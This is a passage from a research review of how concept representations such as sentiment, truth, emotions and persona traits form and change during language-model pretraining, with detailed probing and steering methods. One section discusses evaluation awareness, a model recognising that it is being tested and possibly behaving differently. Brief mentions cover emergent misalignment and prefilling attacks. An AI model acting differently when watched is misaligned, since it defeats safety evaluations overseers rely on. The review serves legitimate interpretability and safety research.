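- chance that this was a random digit that came out as 1: 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives beliefs of 2/3 and 1/3. The next digit is therefore random with probability 2/3 and a fixed 0 with probability 1/3.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a different three-state process and found that a linear map from its activations recovered these probabilities. The match improved gradually during training, along with the model's predictions. They give no step counts, and their processes have only three to five hidden states. Still, the result is a reason to expect representations of a situation to develop gradually during training rather than appear suddenly.

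### Is this a test?

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would make safety evaluations misleading. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that represents being tested. They computed it from 16 pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether the model is talking to a real user or an evaluator, then used it to separate ordinary user requests from questions in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 in all six finished models.

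In OLMo 3, the direction separated the two kinds of prompt in the base models, and supervised fine-tuning improved the separation. The direction therefore appears by the end of pretraining, but Heidari and colleagues tested no earlier checkpoints. The base model's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the later models' directions at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion. In the smaller model, post-training changed the direction about as much as it changed the moral directions described earlier, and far less than the refusal direction.

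The direction may partly reflect what tests look like. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes standard probes that classified more than 94% of benchmark-style prompts as tests even when the context was ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues reduced this risk by building the direction from closely matched pairs. Their test prompts still differ in topic, style and length, which could account for some of the score.

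Models rarely write about being tested until post-training. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave 444 safety prompts to five pretraining checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model. Even at the last checkpoint, only about 1.2% of the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test. The rate was much higher during supervised fine-tuning, fell after preference optimisation and rose again during reinforcement learning.

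The fine-tuning data probably explain the first increase, since 21% of the example answers to a sample of safety prompts raised the possibility of a test. But the direction barely moved after supervised fine-tuning (cosines of at least 0.998). How often a model mentions tests is therefore a poor guide to when it begins to represent them.

### Stored facts and worked-out states compared

| Ability | Source of the information | Evidence of appearance | Sizes at which it did not appear |
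|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | weights | 6.3 billion tokens (Pythia, 6.9 billion weights) | not tested |
| Comparing two areas | weights | 400 billion (OLMo 2, 32 billion) | 1 and 7 billion |
| Binding a task to an entity | prompt | between 17 and 67 billion (Pythia, 1.4 billion) | 160 and 410 million |
| Retrieving a label by class | prompt | by 630 billion (OLMo 2, 7 billion) | 1 billion |

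The best evidence that models represent stored facts before the state of a situation comes from two studies of the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model. At step 8,000, or 17 billion tokens, it already recalled about half of the simple facts but named the right task in only 20% of the binding prompts, close to the one-in-six baseline. Both figures come from the model's answers, so the difference isn't caused by comparing a probe with behaviour. However, the tests are not equally hard. The binding prompts contain five wrong answers and a block of distracting text, and the model might have succeeded earlier in training with a shorter list.

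The model size needed seems to depend more on what the model has to do with the information than on where the information comes from. Pythia models needed about a billion weights to read a binding from the prompt, and larger ones ended with similar accuracy. In OLMo 2, retrieval by class appeared at 7 billion weights but not at 1 billion, and comparing areas appeared only at 13 billion and above. A small model may therefore hold the facts an overseer wants to read, even if it can't combine them in an answer.

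## How long after a concept can be read can it be used to steer?

Three studies suggest very different delays. Directions for character traits steer OLMo 3 after 12.6 billion tokens, while directions for emotions steer CrystalCoder only after several hundred billion. In Pythia, a probe can read the answers to simple tasks almost from the start, but its direction rarely steers the model. Differences in how the researchers steered probably explain much of this disagreement. None of the studies dated both reading and steering for the same concept, so they can only put rough limits on the delay.

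### Emotions in CrystalCoder

She and colleagues studied anger, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and disgust. They took a CrystalCoder checkpoint every 15,000 steps and fine-tuned each one briefly on dialogues, because the base model didn't reply sensibly to messages and, for example, responded to an insult by writing about a New Zealand band.

To find a direction for anger, they paired short scenarios, such as someone cutting into a queue and a friend paying a compliment, and recorded the activation at the end of each. They subtracted one activation from the other in each pair and took the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. They then added this direction to the top ten of the model's 32 layers while it replied to a user. ChatGPT rated the anger in each reply on a scale where the finished chat model's steered reply counted as 10.

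Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of training, when the effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early, while sadness, surprise and disgust became steerable later, and only weakly. The model could write angrily on request before steering could make it do so.

The percentages probably refer only to the second of CrystalCoder's three training phases. The tested checkpoints are 15,000 steps apart, and the paper lists most of them 7 percentage points apart, so 100% is about 214,000 steps, or 927 billion tokens, which is the length of the second phase. If the percentages do refer only to that phase, anger became steerable after about 975 billion tokens, slightly later than the estimates given earlier, and the tests did not cover the first 345 billion tokens.

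The study is only weak evidence that anger was readable long before it could be used to steer. It used no trained probes and instead measured readability as the dot product between a concept's direction and activations on new scenarios. For anger, this dot product looked like noise before 48% of training and passed 0.8 in the upper layers only after 68%. By this measure, anger became readable and steerable at about the same time.

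The method may also have missed an earlier direction for anger. At early checkpoints, the first principal component accounted for about as much variation as the next few, so no single direction stood out. A trained probe or a difference in means might still have found one. Steering with it would probably have been unreliable, though. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that a vector steers better when the individual differences it is computed from point in similar directions.

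The fixed strength of 40 makes checkpoints hard to compare, for the reason given earlier. The results were also sensitive to the settings. In the finished chat model, adding the happiness direction to the top 7 layers at a strength of 40 left the reply subdued, while adding it to the top 11 at the same strength produced a gushing reply. Adding it to the top 15 at a strength of 60 produced near-nonsense about sunshine.

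### Answers to simple tasks in Pythia

Xun tested six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints each, on four families of templated tasks. One family tests the answer format alone. The others add distracting text, make the right answer conflict with a learned expectation, or include related but wrong material. None of the tasks involves a safety concept.

Xun's measures use the answer margin, which is the score the model gives to a designated answer minus the highest score of any other token:

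- Internal readability is the AUROC of a logistic regression probe on the activations.
- Behavioural readability is the AUROC of the model's own answer margin, used in place of the probe's score.
- Causal efficacy is the change in the answer margin when Xun adds the probe's direction to the activations, compared with the change from random directions of the same length.

The comparison with random directions gives a z-score:

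z = (effect of the probe's direction − mean effect of random directions) ÷ standard deviation of the random effects

A score between −2 and 2 counts as no different from random. The table gives the results for the 12-billion-parameter model.

| Step | Tokens | Probe AUROC | AUROC of the model's own answers | Steering z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | at least 0.990 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
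| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | at least 0.990 | 0.512 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 8.4 billion | at least 0.990 | 0.632 | +0.63 |
| 8,000 | 17 billion | at least 0.990 | 0.561 | +2.49 |
| 16,000 | 34 billion | at least 0.990 | 0.662 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 67 billion | at least 0.990 | 0.752 | +1.04 |
| 64,000 | 134 billion | at least 0.990 | 0.815 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | at least 0.990 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

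Across all six sizes, steering did no better or worse than random directions in 43 of 48 cases. It did better only once, in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by the next checkpoint. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions in 48 cases, so this one is weak evidence that steering worked. The four cases where steering did worse are harder to attribute to chance, because all of them are among the 12 cases at steps 1,000 and 2,000. Steering towards the answer seems to have pushed some models slightly away from it at those steps.

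The results at late checkpoints are the most surprising, because the larger models did the tasks well by then and the probe's direction still had no effect. Steering also failed at step 1,000, but that was to be expected because these models could barely do the tasks. Since steering never worked, the study can't measure the delay between when a concept can be read and when it can be used to steer. It only shows that 300 billion tokens of training were not enough with this method.

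The push may have been too weak. At the standard strength (a vector of length 1), the largest change in the margin between the designated answer and its strongest rival was 0.016, which changes the odds between them by 1.6%. Random directions typically moved the margin by 0.004 to 0.033, depending on the model's size. Xun reports that other strengths made no difference and argues that a direct push is the strictest test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering. But if hardly any direction moves the output, the test can't show much about the probe's direction in particular.

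The fixed length also makes checkpoints hard to compare, as in the CrystalCoder study. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the typical size of the activations along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. A push of length 1 is therefore 26 times the typical size at step 1,000 and less than half of it at the end.

Xun interprets this growth to mean that the model represents the answer more and more strongly while later layers make little use of it. The evidence is that in the three largest models, at the end of training, the effect of steering is at most 0.11% of the activations' size along the direction. But this ratio divides a change in output scores by a size in activation space, and these have different units, so the result is not a true percentage. The ratio would also fall as activations grow, even if steering worked equally well throughout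 training.

Xun repeated the tests on two sizes of OLMo 2. Probes again succeeded from the earliest checkpoint and steering again did no better than random, but the pattern was less pronounced. Xun had decided in advance to rate any replication with fewer than three model sizes as "weak" at best.

### What differs between the studies

Moskvoretskii and colleagues got a very different result with their persona vectors, which steer OLMo 3 within the first 0.22% of pretraining.

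| | CrystalCoder | Pythia | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | emotions | answers to templated tasks | character traits |
| Number of weights | 6.7 billion | 160 million to 12 billion | 7 billion |
| Direction | first principal component of paired differences | logistic regression probe | difference in means over the model's own text |
| Where added | top ten layers | one layer | one layer |
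| Strength | fixed at 40 | length 1 | 30 to 50% of the average activation length |
| Measure of success | ChatGPT's rating relative to the finished model | change in the answer margin | a judge model's rating relative to unsteered text |

Model size can't explain the disagreement. CrystalCoder and OLMo 3 are almost the same size, yet their reported onsets differ by a factor of more than 70 in tokens. Pythia models both smaller and larger than these two gave null results.

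Pythia's result may differ from the others because of the type of concept tested. A model can make a reply ruder or angrier with many words, whereas the answer margin depends on just two tokens. This doesn't explain the difference between CrystalCoder and OLMo 3, because emotions and character traits are both matters of style.

Fine-tuning is a good candidate for explaining why the two studies differ. Before asking each checkpoint to respond angrily, She and colleagues fine-tuned it on dialogues, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered base models as they continued a story. Without steering, one of the dialogue-tuned models answered an insult by thanking the user. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3 became barely ruder when steered with its own impoliteness vector, so fine-tuning could also have hidden the effect of an anger direction.

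How well steering works also depends on the layer. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied finished models that process text, sound and images. In one with 28 layers, emotion probes worked best at the last layer, but adding a direction for joy there raised the measured joy by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as a random direction. Adding directions to four middle and late layers raised it by 0.55. Part of this 26-fold gap comes from using four layers instead of one, since a single middle layer gave only 0.15. Still, Xun chose the layer by probe score, which is a poor guide to where steering will work when every probe scores close to 1.

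Even the early result for OLMo 3 gives only an upper limit on the delay, because the traits may have become readable at any point up to about 12.6 billion tokens. The delay for the harm directions described earlier seems much longer, from near initialisation to about 420 billion tokens, but part of it arises because the early probes could rely on individual words.

### Why the best probe can steer badly

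The direction that classifies best can differ from the one that later layers respond to. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. The first averages 2 higher in cheerful sentences than in gloomy ones, with a variance of 4 within each class. The second averages only 1 higher, but its variance within each class is 0.25. The two numbers vary independently within each class.

The difference in means is (2, 1). The best linear probe divides each number's difference by that number's variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). This is the same direction as (1, 8), so the probe relies almost entirely on the second number, which varies less. If both classes follow normal curves, the probe's AUROC is 0.94, compared with 0.81 for the difference in means.

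If later layers use only the first number to predict the next word, a push of length 1 along the difference in means raises that number by 2/√5 = 0.89. The same push along the probe's direction raises it by 1/√65 = 0.12, so the probe's direction is about a seventh as effective for steering, even though it classifies better. If later layers used only the second number, the probe's direction would steer better, so geometry alone doesn't determine which direction to use.

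Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three finished assistants with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a range of directions between the best probe and the difference in means:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ measures how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. The formula gives the probe (1, 8) from the example above when λ is 0, and (1, 2) when λ is 1. As λ grows, the result approaches the difference in means, (2, 1). To compare directions fairly, they adjusted each push so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

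For both truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference in means than the direction that classified best was. The best probes classified with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But when steering truthfulness, the best probe had only 21 to 64% as much effect on the model's answers as the difference in means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means.

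Given these results, Xun's choice of a probe direction plausibly weakened steering, but it probably doesn't explain why steering failed almost completely, since even the worst truthfulness probe kept a fifth of the effect. The probes in this comparison also came from a formula rather than from logistic regression, which can give a different direction when the classes separate perfectly.

### Probes restricted to responsive directions

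A direct way to find out which directions later layers respond to is to calculate how a small change in an activation alters the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, did this for 50 concepts in four model families. They measured a concept by the total probability of words that express it, and broke the effect of a small push into three factors:

change in probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

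Capacity is how much the push changes the output scores. Alignment is how closely those changes match a shift towards the concept's words over others. Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability the concept's words already have. It is 0.3 when P = 0.1 and 0.01 when P = 0.0001, so the same push has 30 times less effect at the lower probability.

Few directions have high capacity. In a typical context, the output's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Difference-in-means directions had 26% more capacity than trained probe directions, which had 38% more than random directions.

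Shafran and Geva then trained probes restricted to responsive directions. For each concept, they found the 128 directions with the highest capacity and, after every training step, removed the part of the probe outside them. Median steering scores, which measure both concept expression and fluency, rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe reads therefore helps detect the concept but has little influence on the output.

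The restricted probes often steered only about as well as the difference in means, which is far simpler to compute. This supports using the difference in means in checkpoint studies, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did.

The three factors also suggest why steering might begin late even when the direction is correct. A checkpoint that almost never writes angry replies has low responsiveness, so steering should become easier once the model learns to write them. This fits the order in CrystalCoder, where the model could write angrily on request before steering worked. Low alignment can reverse the effect of steering, as may have happened in Xun's four negative cases. But Shafran and Geva tested only finished models, so these explanations are untested on early checkpoints. Repeating the Pythia experiment with restricted probes and stronger steering would help distinguish a poor direction from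 a real lack of influence.

### The output layer has to learn too

Steering can change the text only through the output layer, whose token vectors turn the final activation into a score for each token. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the effect of a steering direction depends on how it projects through this layer. The output layer is still developing early in training.

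In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the output layer's token vectors at different points in training to recognise 35 broad word categories, such as animals, from the WordNet dictionary. They counted a category as decodable once accuracy was roughly five percentage points above its level at initialisation, which is a low threshold. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia, all 35 categories met it by step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, and by then also beat controls matched for features such as word frequency and length. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the median category became decodable at step 512.

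In the three Pythia sizes tested, the output layer as a whole changed most between steps 512 and 1,600 (about 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens). In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the largest change also came early, between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but it was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

During training, activations can contain information before the output layer uses it. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, a probe could tell almost perfectly by step 512 whether the subject of such sentences was singular or plural, while the model's choice between the two verbs was still at chance.

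He and colleagues then tested whether the output layer's learning speed affects this gap. They trained three models with 31 million parameters from the same initial weights on the same 10 billion tokens, setting the output layer's learning rate to a quarter of the normal rate in one, the normal rate in another and four times the normal rate in the third. The output layer's features typically peaked at step 128 in the slow model, 64 in the normal one and 32 in the fast one. A fourth model, with a warm-up half as long, had the same timing as the normal one.

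At first, a probe could read more about how common the next token would be than the model expressed. This gap closed by step 1,024 in the normal and fast models and by step 2,048 in the slow one, though the models' final losses were nearly the same. This is good evidence that the output layer's learning rate can affect how early a model begins to express something it already represents. The effect may be smaller in larger models, because the output layer holds 42% of the weights in these small models but about 10% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. He and colleagues also trained each version only once.

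They didn't test steering, but an output layer that is still developing could plausibly weaken or misdirect it in the first few billion tokens. Xun's four negative results are at 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, close to the period when Pythia's output layer changes most. The developing output layer can't explain why steering still failed at 300 billion tokens in Pythia, or why steering for anger took almost a trillion tokens to work in CrystalCoder. The direction, the steering strength and the fine-tuning are more likely causes of those results.

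## Does a concept stay in place once it has appeared?

Most features that researchers have followed through pretraining last until near the end, although their directions keep rotating. It is less certain that the model keeps using them. On some tests, a model's behaviour reverses within 20 billion tokens and then switches back.

A concept can fail to stay in place in three ways, and each has its own sign.

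| What changes | Sign |
|---|---|
| The direction rotates, but the information stays | An old probe fails at a later checkpoint, and a newly trained one succeeds |
| The information fades | Even a newly trained probe scores lower than before |
| The model stops relying on the direction | A new probe succeeds, but removing its direction no longer changes the output |

Suppose the mean activations for cheerful and gloomy text differ by (3, 1) at one checkpoint and by (−1, 3) at a later one. The dot product of these differences is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so a probe along the old direction can't separate the later means. A new probe can still separate them because they are as far apart as before.

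### Rotation and fading

*PolyPythias* reports how far probes turned between consecutive tested checkpoints on seven tasks, including sentiment, topic and parts of speech. The angle grew until about step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), stayed high until about step 10,000, and then shrank to around 20 degrees by the end. Scores on most tasks had levelled off by step 10,000, so the directions kept rotating even though the probes could still read the information. The angle roughly followed the learning rate, perhaps because smaller weight updates turn directions less. Some of the measured rotation is probably noise in the probes. Rotation also varies between concepts. For example, OLMo 3's persona vectors turned much further after they first appeared than its moral directions did.

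Fading is rarer in these results. In the smallest Pythia models, probe scores fell again late in training. The paper links this to "saturation", a decline that occurs when a model's activations have too few dimensions for what the output layer has to express.

Individual facts can fade too. Ai2 describes an experiment in which researchers restarted training from OLMo checkpoints and inserted new facts, which the model learned and later forgot. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) extrapolates that the 7-billion-weight model would lose its whole gain on the wording of repeated passages after about 100 billion more tokens at an early checkpoint and 390 billion at a late one. A truth probe could therefore score lower because the model has forgotten the facts, even if its truth direction is intact.

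### How a crosscoder works

A probe can follow only a concept that someone has chosen and labelled. A crosscoder finds features without labels and matches them across checkpoints. It takes the activations that several checkpoints produce on the same token and converts them into one shared list of features, f. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation from that list:

f = σ(Σ E_c a_c + b)

â_c = D_c f + b_c

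Here a_c is the activation at checkpoint c, and â_c is its reconstruction. E_c and D_c are matrices learned for that checkpoint, b and b_c are constants, and σ sets negative or weak values to zero. The list has thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero on any one token. Each column of D_c is one feature's direction at checkpoint c.

Training the crosscoder reduces both the error in the rebuilt activations and a penalty that grows with each feature's activity and the length of its directions. The penalty shrinks a feature's direction at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help rebuild the activations, so the length indicates how strongly the feature is present. If a feature's direction is (0, 0) at step 512, (1, 0) at step 1,000 and (0.6, 0.8) at step 2,000, the feature appeared between the first two checkpoints and then turned by 53 degrees without weakening.

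The crosscoder uses all the checkpoints together to determine whether a feature is active. If only the late checkpoints encode a concept, an early one can still get a direction for it by encoding a word that often accompanies the concept. This weakness resembles the problem with probes at step 0.

### Features that appear, persist and vanish

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They found two main kinds of feature. The first kind exists in the untrained network, drops and recovers around step 128, and then gradually decays. The second mostly begins to form around step 1,000. In the first two layers of the smaller model, most features are of the first kind, which fits early layers' tendency to encode single tokens.

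To check that length measures presence, a probe was trained at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probe's error tended to be lower when the feature's direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

Most of the features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. This result is stronger than it sounds, because 11 of the checkpoints come before step 1,000. A feature that forms at step 1,000 can be present in at most 21 checkpoints, so if it passes 60%, it is missing from at most one of them. But a feature counts as present whenever its length exceeds 0.3, so it may have weakened considerably and still be counted.

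Ge and colleagues also report a turning point at step 1,000. Feature directions from before that step are nearly perpendicular to those from after it, and the later directions rotate slowly. The sharp turn may be partly an artefact, because a feature that has barely formed has no well-defined direction.

New features continue to form long after this point. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token formed at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which recognise a repeated sequence and help predict that the same continuation will follow again, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

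A feature can also persist while the model's reliance on it changes. *Crosscoding Through Time* estimates how much setting a feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form, and then computes each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| ÷ sum of |effects| at all checkpoints

These are four features from the 1-billion-weight Pythia.

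| The feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the word fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy on these grammatical tests hardly changed after 4 billion tokens, but the features behind it changed. Ge and colleagues saw a similar change in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where three features that mark the intervening phrase each contributed most at different times. A steady score on a task is therefore weak evidence that a model still does the task in the same way. The shares also ignore the sign of the effect, so a feature that switches from helping to hurting can look stable.

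A feature may also seem to vanish because it has merged into a broader one. After 6 billion tokens of training, the feature that detected main verbs in BLOOM, a multilingual model, responded only to English. By 341 billion tokens, the most influential features for number agreement overlapped much more across English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, although accuracy was similar to what it had been at 55 billion tokens.

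### Sudden switches in behaviour

The most dramatic changes come from tests of behaviour. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus prompts that a model can answer with either a shallow rule or a general one. In one test, the answers to a list of sums happen to run in order:

8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2, 192 − 189 = 3, 68 − 60 = ?

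A model answers 4 if it continues the run and 8 if it does the arithmetic. With 32 worked sums in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call these swings mode-hopping and found them in both model families.

Another test checks whether a model judges claims by whether they are true or by whether they sound true. The examples in the prompt are obvious, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, so both rules fit them. The test claims are surprising truths, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", or common misconceptions, and a model that judges by plausibility gets them wrong. Accuracy jumped up and down over pretraining instead of rising steadily. A truth probe tested only on obvious claims could miss a switch between the two rules,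 because both give the same answers on those claims.

For the persona test, Wen and colleagues put 90 to 102 unremarkable facts about a historical figure in the prompt, such as the name of Hitler's dog, then asked for the person's name and further facts, such as their doctor's name. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 identified Hitler about 90% of the time. Its accuracy on the further questions swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. There are only five test questions per person, so one changed answer can move the score by 20 points.

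The switches also affect fine-tuning. Training a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different pretraining checkpoints on the same insecure code. Some became more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely, and the effect switched between the two repeatedly over pretraining.

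They tested several other explanations.

| Explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Scores are noisy on every test | Accuracy on ten ordinary datasets was stable |
| Accuracy exaggerates small changes | The difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers also jumped |
| The model doesn't follow the answer format | Outside the persona test, they compared the probabilities of set answers |
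| Each training step disturbs the model | One extra step barely changed the probabilities, even at a high learning rate |
| The weights oscillate around a good solution | Averaging five successive checkpoints reduced the switching but did not stop it |
| The models are undertrained | They had 9 to 90 times the text that a standard rule recommends for their size |

These checks make simple noise unlikely, but two of them are weaker than they look. Probabilities can exaggerate a gradual change. If the log-odds of the right answer move from −2 to +2, its probability rises from 12% to 88%, so the underlying preference may drift more smoothly than the curves suggest. A single step is also a poor test of drift over the thousands of steps between checkpoints.

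Wen and colleagues propose that general mechanisms compete for limited capacity with shallow ones the model learned earlier, and that recent training data may determine which wins. In support, they report that larger models generalised more often, while smaller ones often stayed with the shallow rule. They also continued training one checkpoint on data chosen to favour either the number pattern or the arithmetic. Its behaviour settled in the intended direction, whereas with random data it kept switching. This is good evidence that data matters, at least for that test, but it doesn't show that the mechanisms compete for capacity.

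A checkpoint's performance on one reversed-label test also doesn't reliably predict its performance on another. Across checkpoints, scores on two sets of film reviews with reversed labels had a correlation of only 0.43, and scores on reversed sentiment and topic tests were almost uncorrelated.

All of these tests measure answers, so any link to directions is an inference. The best clue to directions comes from the test with reversed labels, where the prompt labels positive reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive", and the model has to do the same. The model gained and lost this ability during training, but with ordinary labels Wen and colleagues found stable accuracy of 80 to 100% on the same kinds of task. The model evidently kept the information about sentiment and changed how it used it, which resembles the third row of the opening table. Running a sentiment probe before and after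 one of these changes, and removing the direction it finds, would test this.

The choice of checkpoint can also matter after post-training. Wen and colleagues picked two checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly, and gave both the same further training.

| Result after further training | 4.5 trillion tokens | 4.9 trillion tokens |
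|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, after training on mathematics | 36.3% | 29.8% |
| Robustness to prefilling attacks after general post-training | 53% | 21% |

In a prefilling attack, someone writes the first words of a compliant answer for the model to continue. The earlier checkpoint also did better on both measures than the final checkpoints of pretraining and mid-training. Because the researchers chose two extremes, the gap is a poor guide to how much a typical choice of checkpoint would matter.

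### Does the order repeat with another random seed?

No published study appears to have compared the onsets of several safety-relevant directions across seeds of the same model. The nearest evidence comes from *PolyPythias*, where ten runs at each of five model sizes gave similar probe curves for all seven tasks, including sentiment. Scores began to rise around step 1,000 regardless of seed. Two of the ten runs at 410 million weights had sudden jumps in the loss and worse final performance. The paper gives average curves and their spread. These show that the broad timing repeats across seeds, but not that two concepts with close onsets appear in the same order each time.

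Behaviour varies more. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same runs and found that a skill such as completing a repeated string could appear at very different training steps. It never appeared in some small models, but it did appear in all ten runs at 160 and 410 million weights. Performance jumped when attention heads learned which tokens to attend to, and copying the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the next checkpoint recovered most of the improvement. However, each measurement uses a single prompt, and the timing also varies between prompts for the same skill.

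Baherwani and colleagues trained models on a synthetic task with 16 rules to learn, each of which depends on three input digits. Models trained with different random seeds learned the rules in different orders. The rules have the same form and are about equally hard, so we would expect this result if chance decides the order when nothing else does.

The order seems more robust when tasks differ in difficulty. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports results for three seeds at each of six model sizes. The point at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, but models still learned easy tasks early and hard ones late.

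Different models also tend to learn tasks in a similar order. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) recorded when ten models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families reached a fixed accuracy on each of 91 simple tasks. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. These models differ in data and size as well as seed, so changing only the seed is unlikely to change the broad order much. But the agreement dropped substantially when the threshold was a share of each model's own best score. Tasks that a model never learned also tied for last place, which can raise the correlation between models that fail at the same tasks.

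The random seed probably matters most early in training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of five Pythia runs at each model size. The predictions first became more similar as the models learned how common each token is. They diverged sharply between steps 256 and 2,000 (0.5 to 4.2 billion tokens), as the models began to use context. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smallest never did. The runs agreed most on frequent tokens, while their predictions of rare tokens ended up further apart than before training.

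In OLMo 2, the probes for moral words and sentiment both reached their thresholds within the range where the Pythia runs diverged, so their order could easily reverse in another run. The slower rise of context-dependent moral meaning is more likely to recur because the task is harder.

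## Does the frequency of a concept in the data explain when it appears?

For simple factual relations, such as which currency a country uses, frequency in the training data is a good guide to when a linear representation forms. For sentiment, truth, harm and refusal, no published study appears to have compared how often the concept comes up in the data with when its linear representation forms. "Frequency" can also mean at least three things, and the order of the concepts can depend on which one is used.

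### Three things to count

Take the concept of lying. These counts, for a million tokens of text, are invented.

| Meaning of frequency | What is counted | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | occurrences of "lie" | 100 |
| Co-occurrence | passages with both "lie" and "alibi" | 5 |
| Use frequency | tokens that are easier to predict for a model that knows someone is lying | 2,000 |

A count of the word "lie" includes sentences such as "I need to lie down", which have nothing to do with deceit. A count of the passages where the concept of lying helps a model predict the text includes some that never mention lying. For example, a character in a novel buries a knife in the garden and, a page later, tells the police that he slept all night. A model that represents his claim as a lie can better predict what the police will find.

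The third meaning comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. In their theory, a model's knowledge consists of separate skills that it either has or lacks, and training adds the most useful skills first. A skill's usefulness is

saving per token = share of tokens where the skill helps × average saving on those tokens

If recognising lies helps on 0.2% of tokens and lowers the loss by 0.5 bits each time, it lowers the average loss by 0.001 bits per token. A skill that helps half as often but lowers the loss by 2 bits each time lowers the average by 0.002 bits per token, so a model should learn it first. How often skills help therefore determines the order only if they all lower the loss by about the same amount when they help.

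Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on 500 artificial tasks. Each task is to determine whether the sum of three particular digits, all 0 or 1, is odd or even, so the tasks are equally hard. The most common task came up about 25 times as often as the tenth most common. Small networks learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency. This shows the effect of frequency alone, but concepts in real text differ in many other ways. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists rival accounts, including some in which one skill is a prerequisite for another. The next section covers those.

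Even if concepts appear in order of frequency, their frequencies may not predict when each one appears. One simple rule is that learning time is proportional to 1/frequency, so a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) contrasts this with a "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills strictly one after another and each takes the same time, however rare it is. Both rules can give the same order, so researchers need the gaps between onsets to distinguish them.

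### A linear map from subject to object

The main evidence on real language models comes from *The Mutual Relationship between Corpus Frequency and Linear Representations in Language Models*, which covers relations such as a country's currency or a company's headquarters. Here, the linear representation is a map between activations instead of a single direction. When a model completes "The currency of Japan is", let s be its activation at "Japan" and o the later activation from which it predicts "yen". The relation is linear if one matrix W and one vector b work for every country:

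o ≈ W s + b

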